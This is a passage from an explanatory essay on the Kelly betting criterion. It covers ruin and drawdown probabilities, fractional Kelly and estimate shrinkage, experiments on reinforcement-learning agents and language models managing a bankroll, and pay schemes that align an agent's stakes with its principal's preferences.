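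The argument that Demski accepts is about competition. SimonM wrote that any other strategy can beat the Kelly strategy at most half the time, which might matter to people who want to be richer than their neighbours. The claim is wrong as stated, since a bettor who stakes 40% on the first flip of the 60/40 coin and 20% afterwards stays ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. But the Kelly bettor almost surely overtakes anyone who keeps to a different fixed stake, and a person can want that without having log utility.

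SimonM had a less formal reason for using the rule. He had no clear idea of his utility function, but wanted a way of betting that he could repeat without risking ruin. Demski came to agree. People find the Kelly bettor's behavior sensible and the all-in bettor's crazy, so they learn that their own preferences are closer to logarithmic than to linear. Demski still considers the Kelly criterion a decent rule of thumb, because human utility seems to be roughly logarithmic in money.

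This reasoning gives the all-in agent no reason to change its stake. At the start of a conversation with two other forum members in *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Baker believed that someone with linear utility should bet cautiously in the early rounds of a long game. He tried to prove this by working backwards from the last bet, but found that such a person should stake everything every time.

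An agent that maximizes expected money can accept every theorem in Kelly's favour and still bet more than Kelly allows. It will almost certainly go broke, and a Kelly bettor will almost certainly finish ahead of it, but its calculation already includes the probabilities of those outcomes. The small chance of an enormous fortune still makes its expected money higher than the Kelly bettor's. Its preferences are strange by human standards, but they are consistent over any fixed number of rounds.

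A principal who objects must therefore appeal to their own preferences, which also determine the stake they ask for. Dick would tell the agent to cut its stake on the 60/40 coin from 100% to the Kelly stake of 20%. Tom would be almost as unhappy with the all-in agent as Dick would be, but if the agent switched to the Kelly stake, Tom would tell it to bet nearly twice as much.

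## How do ruin and growth change when the stake is cut or raised?

On the same 60/40 coin, Tom wants to bet nearly twice as much as Dick, and Harriet about half as much as Dick. For any of them, ruin can mean that the money reaches zero, which ends the betting for good, or that it falls so low that the bettor gives up or can't afford the smallest bet allowed. The Kelly stake keeps the money from reaching zero, but it leaves a large chance of losing most of it at some point.

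### Losing everything

An agent that stakes everything survives each round with probability p, so its chance of going broke within T rounds is 1 − pᵀ. On the 60/40 coin, that is 40% after one round, 92% after five and 99.4% after ten.

A bettor who stakes a fixed $1 each time is much safer. Let r be the chance of ever being $1 behind. The bettor either loses the first flip, with probability q, or wins it and then has to fall by $2, which means falling by $1 twice. So

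r = q + pr²

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. When the coin favours the bettor, the correct solution is q/p. A bettor who starts with n dollars must fall another $1 behind n times to go broke, so the chance of ruin in an endless series of bets is (q/p)ⁿ. On the 60/40 coin, this chance is about 1.7% for a bettor who starts with $10 and 0.03% for one who starts with $20.

Thorp notes that the smallest possible bet gives the lowest chance of ruin but also the lowest expected profit. Someone who bets $1 a round on this coin makes 20 cents a round on average, however rich they become.

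The risk of ruin depends on the odds as well as the edge. Whelan (2025) extends the problem to bets that rarely win but pay several times the stake. The loaded die from the Kelly formula, which wins 20% of the time at 5 to 1, has the same edge as the coin. For the die, the equation becomes r = 0.8 + 0.2r⁶, so r ≈ 0.927. A bettor with $10 who stakes $1 a roll therefore goes broke about 47% of the time.

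A bettor who stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth, less than 100%, never reaches zero if money is perfectly divisible, because each bet leaves some money unstaked. Real bets have a minimum size, but Thorp reports that the chance of ruin is negligible when the minimum is small compared with the starting wealth.

Borrowing can make ruin possible again, even at the Kelly stake. Thorp estimates that the Kelly stake in shares of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, would have been 6.2 times the investor's own money, most of it borrowed. That calculation assumes that prices move in tiny steps and that the investor can adjust the loan after each one. In October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 23% in a day. A fall of that size would cost an investor with that stake 143% of their own money. Thorp advises against borrowing so much.

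### Losing most of it

At a 20% stake, three straight losses leave a bettor with 51% of what they had. SimonM (2021) points out in *Never Go Full Kelly* that this happens about once every 24 flips. The bettor is often well ahead by then, so a more useful figure is the chance of ever falling to some fraction x of the starting wealth.

Suppose the bettor starts with wealth 1 and bets c times the Kelly stake on an even-money coin with edge e, so the fraction of wealth staked each round is f = ce. X is again +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. We first find a positive power θ for which the average of (1 + fX)^(−θ) is 1. The average of W^(−θ), where W is wealth, then stays at 1 however many rounds the bettor plays.

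Now suppose the bettor stops if wealth falls to x. W^(−θ) then equals x^(−θ). Otherwise, wealth grows without limit and W^(−θ) shrinks to zero. If P is the chance of ever falling to x, the average of W^(−θ) is P × x^(−θ). This average must equal 1, so P = x^θ.

For small bets,

(1 + fX)^(−θ) ≈ 1 − θfX + ½θ(θ + 1)f²X²

Since X averages e and X² is always 1, the right-hand side averages 1 when e = ½(θ + 1)f. Substituting f = ce gives θ = 2/c − 1, and so

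chance of ever falling to x ≈ x^(2/c − 1)

Thorp reaches the same formula by treating the logarithm of wealth as a continuous random motion. At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance that the bettor's wealth ever falls to half its starting level is 1/2. At half Kelly the exponent is 3, and the chance is 1/8. At double Kelly the exponent is 0, so wealth is certain to fall to half at some point, and to any other level above zero.

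With real coins, the chance of falling below x is slightly smaller, because a losing bet usually takes the bettor past x instead of exactly to it. At a 20% stake on the 60/40 coin, θ is exactly 1. The loss that takes the bettor below half leaves them with between 0.4 and 0.5 of their starting money, so the chance is between 40% and 50%. At a 10% stake, the chance is between 9% and 12%. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, proved more generally that if the average of (growth factor)^(−λ) is at most 1, the chance of ever falling below x is less than x^λ, whatever the bets.

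Hsieh and Barmish measure losses from the highest point the bettor's money has reached so far, which makes the Kelly stake look worse. On a coin that wins 99% of the time, the Kelly stake is 98%, so a single loss takes away 98% of the bettor's money. The chance of at least one such loss in 252 bets is 92%. But each win nearly doubles the bettor's money, so six wins make up for the loss. The fall is therefore frightening but does little lasting harm if the odds really are that good, whereas a 98% stake is disastrous if the true chance of winning is much lower than 99%.

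### What a smaller stake costs

For small bets, the growth rate is about ef − f²/2. With f = ce, this becomes e²(c − c²/2), which has a maximum of e²/2 at c = 1. A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly stake therefore gets about 2c − c² times the maximum growth rate. The table uses this result, the formula for losses, and a formula that Thorp gives for the chance of doubling one's money before halving it.

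| Stake as a multiple of Kelly | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever falling to a tenth | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% | 99% |
| 1/3 | 56% | 3% | 0.001% | 97% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 3/2 | 75% | 79% | 46% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The growth figures are accurate for the coins discussed here. In *Kelly criterion and fractional Kelly strategy for non-mutually exclusive bets*, Jacot and Mochkovitch (2023) calculate that staking 10.1% on the 60/40 coin keeps 75% of the maximum growth.

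Staking half the Kelly amount and staking one and a half times as much give the same growth, but the larger stake is over six times as likely to halve the bettor's money. Raising the stake above the Kelly amount reduces growth and increases danger, and only mean wealth improves. A bettor who stakes less than the Kelly amount also gives up growth but gains safety, and small cuts lose little growth because the growth curve is flat near its peak. Gamblers call staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount "fractional Kelly". In Thorp's experience, most people strongly prefer half Kelly, or something close to it, to the full stake.

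A half Kelly bettor takes about a third longer than a full Kelly bettor to reach a distant target, but can be confident of a profit sooner, because halving the stake halves the swings and reduces the growth rate by only a quarter. On the 60/40 coin, a full Kelly bettor needs about 100 flips to have an 84% chance of being in profit, while a half Kelly bettor needs about 44.

A principal can also choose the stake by deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose they want less than a 10% chance of ever losing 30% of their starting money. In Busseti and colleagues' method, λ is ln 0.1 / ln 0.7, or about 6.46. The largest stake on the 60/40 coin that meets this condition is about 5.4%, a little over a quarter of the Kelly stake, and it keeps 47% of the maximum growth. It also limits the chance of ever losing half the starting money to about 1.1%.

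For a single bet, this method gives a fraction of the Kelly stake, but for several bets at once it can also change how the money is divided among them. In simulations, Busseti and colleagues found that it gave more growth than fractional Kelly for the same risk of loss.

### Who wants half Kelly?

Fractional Kelly is also close to what some expected-utility maximizers choose. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, R = −w u″(w)/u′(w), where u is the utility of wealth w. If R is 2, a 1% rise in wealth makes an extra dollar worth about 2% less. R is 1 for log utility and 1 − γ for power utility with exponent γ.

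For small bets, an investor with constant R chooses the stake that maximizes ef − Rf²/2, which is e/R, or 1/R times the Kelly stake. *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (Rising and Wyner, 2012) derives the same approximation for portfolios of stocks. Harriet, whose utility is −1/w, has an R of 2, so she should bet about half Kelly. Her exact stake on the 60/40 coin is 10.1%, compared with 10% for half Kelly.

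The match is exact if returns follow a lognormal distribution and the investor can adjust the portfolio continuously. For large bets it is rougher. In Ziemba's example of a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, half Kelly means investing a quarter of one's wealth, but Harriet invests two-ninths. (In one passage Ziemba drops the minus sign and gives half Kelly's utility as 1/w, which would make her prefer less money. He gives it correctly elsewhere.)

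Tom's R is 1/2, which corresponds to about double Kelly. His exact stake of 38.5% is just below the point where growth stops, so he still grows richer in the long run. But he has about a 94% chance of falling to a hundredth of his starting money at some point. As R approaches zero, the preferred stake grows without limit, and an agent that maximizes expected money bets all it has and all it can borrow.

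### Seven hundred good bets

Ziemba and Donald Hausch simulated full and half Kelly betting over 700 favourable bets, starting with wealth of 1,000. Each bet returned an average of 1.14 per 1 staked. The bets ranged from even money with a 57% chance of winning, where the Kelly stake was 14% of wealth, to 5-to-1 with a 19% chance, where it was 2.8%. Ziemba gives the results of 1,000 runs, which he used to answer Samuelson's objections.

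| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Worst final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Best | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above 50,000 | 302 | 30 |

In the worst run at the full Kelly stake, the bettor lost 98% of the money after 700 bets, all with the odds in their favour. Betting half as much cut the chance of failing to make a profit from 13% to under 5%, but it rarely produced a fortune.

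The medians are close to what the growth rate predicts, about 16,900 for full Kelly and 8,400 for half Kelly. The best results look too low, however, because with these odds about 8% of full Kelly runs should end above 483,883, and none did. Ziemba also reports a later set of 2,000 runs, which is the better guide to how extreme the results can be. In that set, the best full Kelly result was about 319 million and the worst was 4. For half Kelly, the best was about 1.1 million and the worst was 111.

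### Betting on the wrong odds

All of these figures assume that the bettor knows the odds. Suppose the bettor believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. The right Kelly stake is then 10%, so someone who stakes 20% is betting double Kelly without knowing it. Their growth rate is

0.55 × ln 1.2 + 0.45 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0001

or practically zero. A bettor who stakes half of what they believe to be the Kelly amount grows by 0.5% a round. After 1,000 rounds, the median half Kelly bettor has about 150 times their starting money, while the median full Kelly bettor has lost 13%.

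Thorp compares cases in which the true edge is half the estimated edge, equal to it, or 1.5 times as large. The growth rates below are for a bettor who believes the chance of heads is 60%.

| True chance of heads | Half Kelly (10%) | Full Kelly (20%) | One and a half Kelly (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0001 | −0.0162 |
| 60% | 0.0150 | 0.0201 | 0.0147 |
| 65% | 0.0251 | 0.0404 | 0.0457 |

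The table justifies a smaller stake only if bettors overestimate their edge more often than they underestimate it. If the true chance is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, the average growth at each stake is the same as for a 60% coin, so 20% is still the best stake.

Thorp gives good reasons to think that bettors overestimate their edge. Investors find many of their strategies by searching past data, and some of the patterns they find are due to chance. Strategies that do work attract other people's money, which shrinks the edge. In blackjack, players get tired and make mistakes, and casinos sometimes cheat. He advises staking between half and all of the estimated Kelly amount, which reduces growth by at most about a quarter if the estimate is right.

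He followed similar advice in a 1994 test of a sports betting system, deliberately using low estimates of the edge to size the bets. Over 101 days, a $50,000 bankroll made a profit of $123,000, compared with an expected profit of about $89,000. Some of the difference was probably luck.

Others cut their stakes much further. Ziemba describes an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai in Stewart Enterprises. The investment had an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If success meant exactly doubling, the Kelly stake would be 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba thinks a stake well below 97.5% was sensible, partly because the probabilities could have been wrong and partly because Pabrai had other opportunities.

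An expected-money maximizer stakes everything on any favourable coin, so misjudging the coin's bias changes its bet only if it gets the sign of the edge wrong. Uncertainty about the bias can even make the game more attractive to it, because the gain from a better coin compounds and far outweighs the loss from a worse one. If the same coin is used for all 20 flips and is equally likely to have a 55% or 65% chance of heads, the all-in agent's mean final wealth is about 98 times its starting money, compared with 38 times for a coin known to land heads 60% of the time.

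### Shrinking the estimate

Estimates that are right on average can also lead to over-betting. Suppose a bettor faces many coins that each land heads 60% of the time, but estimates 55% for half of them and 65% for the rest. The bettor stakes 10% on each coin in the first half and 30% on each of the rest, and growth averages 0.0149, compared with 0.0201 with correct estimates. Cutting every stake by a fifth, to 8% and 24%, raises average growth to 0.0161.

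*Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) shows that bettors who rely on estimated probabilities should shrink their stakes in this way. The shrunken stakes did better than ordinary Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data. SimonM's rule of thumb, based on this work, is to stake 1 − 1/(1 + S²) of the Kelly amount, where S is the edge divided by its standard deviation. In the example, S is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the bettor should stake four-fifths of the Kelly amount.

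Abram Demski objected in the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly* that a log-utility bettor with calibrated probabilities should bet full Kelly, however uncertain they feel about each probability. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a 65% chance happen 65% of the time. SimonM replied that he was assuming calibration too.

Demski is right about calibrated probabilities, but the estimates in the example are not calibrated, because the coins rated at 65% land heads only 60% of the time. A bettor who noticed this could correct the estimates to 60% and stake the full Kelly amount of 20% on every coin. Shrinking the stake makes part of that correction without changing the stated probability.

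Rising and Wyner prove that, for portfolios and under their approximation, fractional Kelly based on an investor's raw estimate of returns is the same as full Kelly based on an estimate moved part of the way towards the risk-free interest rate. On an even-money coin, someone who estimates a 60% chance of heads and bets half Kelly stakes the same fraction of their money as someone who estimates 55% and bets full Kelly.

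SimonM applies the same idea to betting markets. If the market's odds imply a 50% chance and the bettor's own estimate is 60%, a bettor who trusts both equally should settle on 55%. A bettor who thinks the odds already reflect everything they know should bet nothing.

The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much evidence the bettor has. Rising and Wyner's formula, applied to a 60/40 coin whose edge the bettor estimates from n past flips, says to stake n/(n + 24) of the estimated Kelly amount. That is half Kelly after 24 flips and 98% of Kelly after 1,000. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 2,500 flips to justify even half Kelly, because a small edge is harder to tell apart from luck. (The formula uses the true edge, so in practice a bettor has to put in an estimate.)

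Rising and Wyner tested the idea on simulated returns for portfolios of 25 S&P 500 stocks. One investor used shrunken estimates of average returns and ordinary estimates of how the stocks varied together. The other used unshrunken averages but knew exactly how the stocks varied together. The first lost far less growth. Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds in practice because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk.

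That may explain why fractional Kelly investors often grow richer than full Kelly ones. But Harriet would want half Kelly even if she knew the odds exactly, and she would want to stake even less if she had to estimate them. Chu, Wu and Swartz also find that the best correction depends on how the bettor weighs different kinds of error. In the sports betting cases they studied, the corrected stakes were always smaller than the Kelly stakes.

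*The Reinforcement Learning Kelly Strategy* (Jiang, Saunders and Weng, 2022) develops reinforcement-learning algorithms for Kelly investing when returns are uncertain, as an alternative to choosing a fraction or a shrinkage formula. The paper reports that these algorithms performed better in extensive simulations. Their objective is still log growth, which penalizes over-betting. Training an agent on the change in money would remove that penalty, however well the agent learned the odds.

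## What do reinforcement-learning agents learn to stake?

An agent rewarded for the change in money should stake everything on a favourable coin, because that maximizes the expected total reward. But training algorithms adjust the agent's policy using results from a limited number of games rather than an exact calculation of this total. Almost all of the expected reward from staking everything comes from winning streaks so rare that they may never happen in training, so a trained agent could be more cautious than its objective implies.

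### Training on money

Baumann and colleagues tried this with the 50/40 coin in their 2023 paper. The agent started each game with 100 and chose what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that brought more reward than expected. They kept the software's default settings and rewarded the agent after each toss with the change in its wealth. After 100,000 training games, they had the trained agent play 100 games of 1,000 tosses each.

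They then trained another agent the same way, but rewarded it with the change in the logarithm of its wealth. The table shows both agents' results and exact figures for three constant stakes.

| | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on money | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Agent trained on log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Constant 10% stake | 5,370 | 14,700 |
| Constant 25% stake (Kelly) | 49,800 | 24.8 million |
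| Constant 100% stake | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.5 × 10²³ |

The agent trained on money lost almost everything in a typical game, although it did not stake everything on every toss. Doing so would have made its median final wealth about 10¹⁷ times smaller. A constant stake of about 69%, nearly three times the Kelly stake, would give the same median as the agent's.

The agent trained on log wealth bet too little. Its median and mean wealth both fit a constant stake of about 10%, and at the Kelly stake of 25% its median would have been almost nine times as high. In some other training runs with the log reward, the agent got stuck staking nothing. A log reward removes the incentive to over-bet, but training may still not find the best stake. The signal is weak because raising the stake from 10% to 25% increases growth only from 0.40% to 0.62% a toss, while a single toss at the higher stake changes wealth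 by 10% or more.

Over 100 test games, the agent trained to maximize average wealth ended with a far lower mean than the agent trained on log wealth. Baumann and colleagues explain that the biggest wins are too rare to show up in 100 games, but that the first agent encountered some in its 100,000 training games and learned to value risky bets highly. When they ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, higher than the other agent's.

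A million games are far too few to measure such a mean. For a player who always stakes everything, most of the mean comes from games with at least 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, which occur about once in 10³⁷ games. For a player who always stakes 69%, the true mean is about 4 × 10¹⁶, and about 360 games in a million would end above 48 billion. One such game would have pushed the measured mean above 48,010. The agent's stake must therefore have varied from toss to toss, perhaps falling as the agent got richer.

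An agent that is rewarded after every toss can learn to bet boldly without ever having a long winning streak, because ordinary tosses are enough for it to learn that it gains more from heads than it loses from tails.

### Learning the right reward from the game

The log reward works for the coin because the designer knows that gains and losses compound. For cases where the designer doesn't know how returns behave, Baumann and colleagues propose a way to work out the reward from data:

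1. Let an agent play one long game and record its wealth and the change in wealth each round. For the coin, they used a game with a 100% stake.
2. Fit a smooth curve, v(w), that gives the average squared change at each level of wealth w.
3. Construct a function h whose slope at w is 1/√v(w), so that it is steep where changes are small and flat where they are large.
4. Train a new agent with the change in h(W) as its reward.

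At a full stake on the coin, the squared change is 0.25w² after heads and 0.16w² after tails, which averages 0.205w². The slope of h is therefore proportional to 1/w, so h is the logarithm. For Kelly's gambler who bets a dollar a week, h is a straight line, so the reward is still money.

With a transformation learned this way, the PPO agent had a median of 17,517 and a mean of 956,884. These results are better than those with the logarithm itself, which the learned transformation is only meant to approximate. The difference may be due to chance, since results varied between training runs, or the learned function may have scaled the rewards in a way that suited PPO better.

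The method accounts for the game but not for the principal's preferences. Tom and Harriet would both get an agent trained on something close to log wealth, although Tom wants to bet well above the Kelly stake and Harriet well below it.

A poorly chosen transformation can make an agent far too cautious. Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, which penalizes uncertain results, often apply an exponential function to the total reward. When Baumann and colleagues tried this on the coin, every risk-averse version of the agent learned to stake nothing. With exponential utility, the best bet is the same sum of money whatever the agent's wealth. For example, if utility is −e^(−w), where w is wealth in dollars, the best bet on this coin is about 25 cents, which is practically zero for an agent with $100.

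They also tried learned transformations on two standard control problems, using a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE. They changed the equipment after training to test whether the agents could cope with unfamiliar conditions. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and they doubled the pole's length. The agent with the transformed reward did slightly better than the ordinary one. In the other task, a jointed arm had to reach a target, and they lengthened one of its segments by half. Only the agent with the transformed reward could still do the task. These results are evidence that the method makes agents more robust, but they don't show that it produces the right stake, because neither task involves compounding bets.

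In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues describe the method's limits. It needs a complete record of returns before it can construct h, so it doesn't suit algorithms that update the policy after every step. It also uses a single function of the total return, but in more complicated environments the right transformation may depend on the agent's situation and actions. The coin avoids this problem because h is the logarithm at any constant stake above zero.

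### Adding growth to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid constructing a transformation. They add an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective:

maximize (1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × growth rate

The designer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent maximizes expected reward as usual, and at 1 it considers only growth.

The growth rate is hard to measure while an agent is still learning, so the algorithm estimates it from short stretches of play. It adds up the rewards from N consecutive steps, takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value, and restores the total's sign. With N = 2, a total of 16 counts as 4 and one of 1,600 counts as 40, so a gain 100 times as large counts only ten times as much. With N = 5, the same increase would count about 2.5 times as much. The algorithm mixes this figure with the ordinary reward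 in the proportion set by λ, and uses the result to update its estimate of how good each action is.

Sheng and Baumann call this figure a modified geometric mean. An ordinary geometric mean doesn't work when rewards can be negative. Their version differs from log utility because it shrinks large losses as much as large gains. A loss of 1,600 counts only ten times as much as a loss of 16, whereas with log utility each further dollar lost counts more than the one before.

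Baumann and colleagues report in the tutorial that the method still learned a winning strategy for the 50/40 coin with λ = 1. Sheng and Baumann also tested it on the pole-balancing task and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It beat standard multi-step learning at every value of λ above zero that they tried in Lunar Lander, and at most values in pole balancing. Both the mean and the median reward rose.

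Sheng and Baumann's theory assumes that the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other. A gambler who goes broke can't bet again, so the assumption fails wherever ruin is possible. Their algorithm also chooses from a fixed list of actions, so a designer would have to specify the possible stakes, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. They leave continuous choices to future work. The designer must also tune λ and N.

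### Repeating the bet

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, kept the reward the same and changed the length of the training games. They trained agents on single-round games and on games in which the agent repeated the same bet several times.

In the simpler experiment, the agent chose between a safe option that multiplied its wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that either doubled or halved it. An agent that maximizes expected money takes the risky option as long as the chance of halving is below 53%, while one that maximizes growth switches to the safe option at 37%. At 45%, for example, the risky option multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average, but typical wealth grows by a factor of only 1.07 a round.

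The agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the total future reward from each available action. The researchers trained 40 agents at each chance of halving. Agents trained on single rounds switched to the safe option at almost exactly the point predicted for maximizing expected money. Those trained on repeated rounds switched earlier, and with more repetitions their switching point moved close to the one predicted for maximizing growth.

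In the other experiment, the agent chose how much of its wealth to put into an investment that either tripled the money or left a fifth of it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the Kelly stake is 37.5%. An expected-money maximizer stakes everything, because each unit invested earns 0.6 on average. (At a win probability of about 86% or more, the Kelly bettor also invests everything, because a loss still leaves a fifth of the money.)

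The agent had two networks, an actor that proposed a stake and a critic that predicted the result. When a stake did better than the critic predicted, training made the actor more likely to propose it again. The actor chose one stake per game, which the environment applied for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The agent then received its total profit as a reward. Over 100,000 games, agents trained on single rounds learned something close to all-or-nothing betting, while those trained on repeated rounds came close to the Kelly stake.

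Verbruggen and colleagues also trained single agents to handle the whole range of win probabilities, instead of a separate agent for each one. These agents also moved towards the Kelly stake as the number of rounds increased, but their training was less stable and needed more and longer games.

### Where does the caution come from?

The agents' move towards Kelly is surprising because their reward was still money. An agent that exactly maximized its expected reward would stake everything in a 20-round game, as it would in a one-round game.

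Verbruggen and colleagues say that repetition exposes the agent to how gains and losses compound, so it learns to maximize growth. They argue that typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience in long games. The 2026 tutorial, which Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis co-wrote, adds that very large returns become "exceptionally rare" as games get longer.

The same facts also fit a less favourable interpretation. The agent may still be optimizing for expected money but estimating it badly, because its training contains too few of the rare wins that make up most of the mean. If so, its caution comes from limited sampling rather than from its objective. This is an inference that Verbruggen and colleagues didn't test.

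In a long game, such as 20 rounds of the investment with equally likely outcomes, staking everything multiplies wealth by about 12,000 on average. About 87% of that average comes from games with at least 18 wins, which occur about once in 5,000 games. Three-quarters of all-in games end in a loss, so the agent would make thousands of adjustments, mostly towards lower stakes, before it played a game that strongly favoured high ones.

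The training software also limits how much the agent can learn from an enormous win. It adjusts the neural network using Adam, a standard method that divides each adjustment by a running measure of how large recent ones have been, so a win a million times larger than usual doesn't change the network a million times as much. Once the agent has cut its stake, it also stops getting wins that large. Twenty straight wins multiply wealth by about 3.5 billion at a full stake, but by only about 73,000 at the Kelly stake.

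An earlier study by the same group, which used tables of values instead of neural networks, also supports the idea that the caution came from missing rare wins. Baumann and colleagues report in the tutorial that agents that kept track of the time step learned the growth-maximizing policy only if they learned from the results of whole games. An algorithm that learns one round at a time can estimate that each all-in round multiplies wealth by 1.6 on average and combine these averages over 20 rounds without ever encountering a game with 18 wins, whereas one that learns from whole games has to encounter the lucky games themselves.

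Limited sampling explains short games less well. In a five-round game, about 72% of the mean result of staking everything comes from winning every round. That happens once in 32 games, so an agent staking everything would win every round in about 3,000 of 100,000 games. Yet Verbruggen and colleagues report that even a fairly small number of repetitions brought the agents' stakes close to the Kelly criterion.

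The deep Q-network's caution is also hard to explain, because it learned from one round at a time. Its training capped the influence of any prediction error larger than 1, so being off by 1,000 had no more influence than being off by 2. This draws the network's estimates towards the median result and away from the mean. But the risky option wins more often than it loses whenever the chance of halving is below 50%, so this effect alone should move the switching point from 53% to about 50%, not to 37%. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 0.8, hundreds of times higher than is usual for Adam, and each update used only two examples. With such rough training, the network's choices may not closely match its objective.

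A direct test would keep the number of rounds fixed and train the agents for much longer, with larger batches of games. Their stakes should stay near Kelly's if they have learned to maximize growth, but should rise if they are cautious because they underestimate the mean.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use repeated rounds to prevent over-betting. Better training would only bring an agent with a log reward closer to the Kelly stake, but it could undo the caution of an agent rewarded with money. In the tutorial, Baumann and colleagues mention the more practical limit that agents have difficulty learning how complex environments change over time. They add that researchers have so far tried all three approaches only in fairly simple environments.

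### Language models with a betting bankroll

Language models can also manage a bankroll without training on the game if they are given betting tools and instructions. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet on the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, the top division of English football. The models had decades of match data and could write and run their own forecasting programs. On each of 120 matchdays, they saw bookmakers' odds and had to place at least one bet, which could be as small as a penny.

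The score for each matchday was the change in log wealth, the reward that favours the Kelly stake. Each model played the season five times, with results scaled to a starting bankroll of £100,000. The last column shows how much worse each model's probabilities were than those implied by the odds, measured by log loss, which penalizes forecasters for giving a low probability to what happened.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Extra log loss |
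|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

No model made money on average. Only three of the 25 runs ended in profit, and six lost the whole bankroll.

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many didn't use it when they placed bets. In nine runs the model bet without a principled way of choosing its stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never ran it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but couldn't use it because of repeated formatting errors. It ended one run by accidentally betting about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

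Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor forecasts, and the models with the worst forecasts also lost the most. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made it even harder to profit. A bettor with no real edge should stake as little as the rules allow, but most of the models estimated that they had an edge. The results therefore don't show that the models are risk-seeking.

Staking less reduces the losses of a bettor who mistakes unfavorable bets for favorable ones, but it can't make those bets profitable. Suppose a model estimates a 55% chance of winning each of 200 even-money bets, when the true chance is 47.5%. If it stakes the full Kelly amount for its estimate, 10% of its wealth on each bet, it typically loses 87% of its money. If it stakes a quarter of that amount, it typically loses 27%.

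The six bankruptcies involved stakes that were far too large as well as poor forecasts, since a bettor who stakes a small fraction of the bankroll each time never reaches zero. But a formatting error or an accidental bet is a failure to carry out a plan, so it is weak evidence of how much risk the model would choose to take.

The two best models were more careful. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently staked a fraction of the Kelly amount, and in one run it cut that fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and made penny bets for the rest of the season. An agent maximizing expected money would have done the same if it had no edge, so we can't infer the model's attitude to risk even from these bets.

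A person with two years' experience building football models made 5.1% on the same season, but from only 39 bets. By that person's own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. One season is too short to rank good bettors reliably. The results also date from April 2026, so they may not apply to the stronger models released since.

A better test of a model's risk preference would give it the odds and a working tool for placing bets. On the 60/40 coin, a stake near 100% would suggest that the model was maximizing expected money, and a stake near 20% would suggest that it was maximizing the expected logarithm of its money or following Kelly's rule.

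## What payment would make the agent stake what its principal wants?

A principal who knew the odds of every bet could tell the agent how much to stake. But the agent usually knows more about the bets, so the principal has to set the pay in advance and let the agent choose the stakes. The right pay makes the agent rank gambles exactly as the principal would.

### Matching the two utilities

Let s(W) be the agent's pay when the principal's final wealth is W, and let u_A and u_P be the utility functions of the agent and the principal. The agent makes the principal's choices if

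u_A(s(W)) = α + β u_P(W), with β > 0

The agent maximizes the expected value of the left side, which equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the principal's expected utility, so the same choice is best for both. No other pay rule works for every gamble, because by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two people who rank all gambles the same way have utility functions that differ only by a constant and a positive multiple.

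For a risk-neutral agent, utility is just the pay itself. If the principal has log utility, the condition becomes

s(W) = a + b ln W

with b above zero. Suppose a and b are both $100 and the fund starts at 1. Here is what the agent earns on one flip of the 60/40 coin.

| Stake | Pay after a win | Pay after a loss | Mean pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $109.53 | $89.46 | $101.50 |
| 20% | $118.23 | $77.69 | $102.01 |
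| 40% | $133.65 | $48.92 | $99.76 |
| 100% | $169.31 | −∞ | −∞ |

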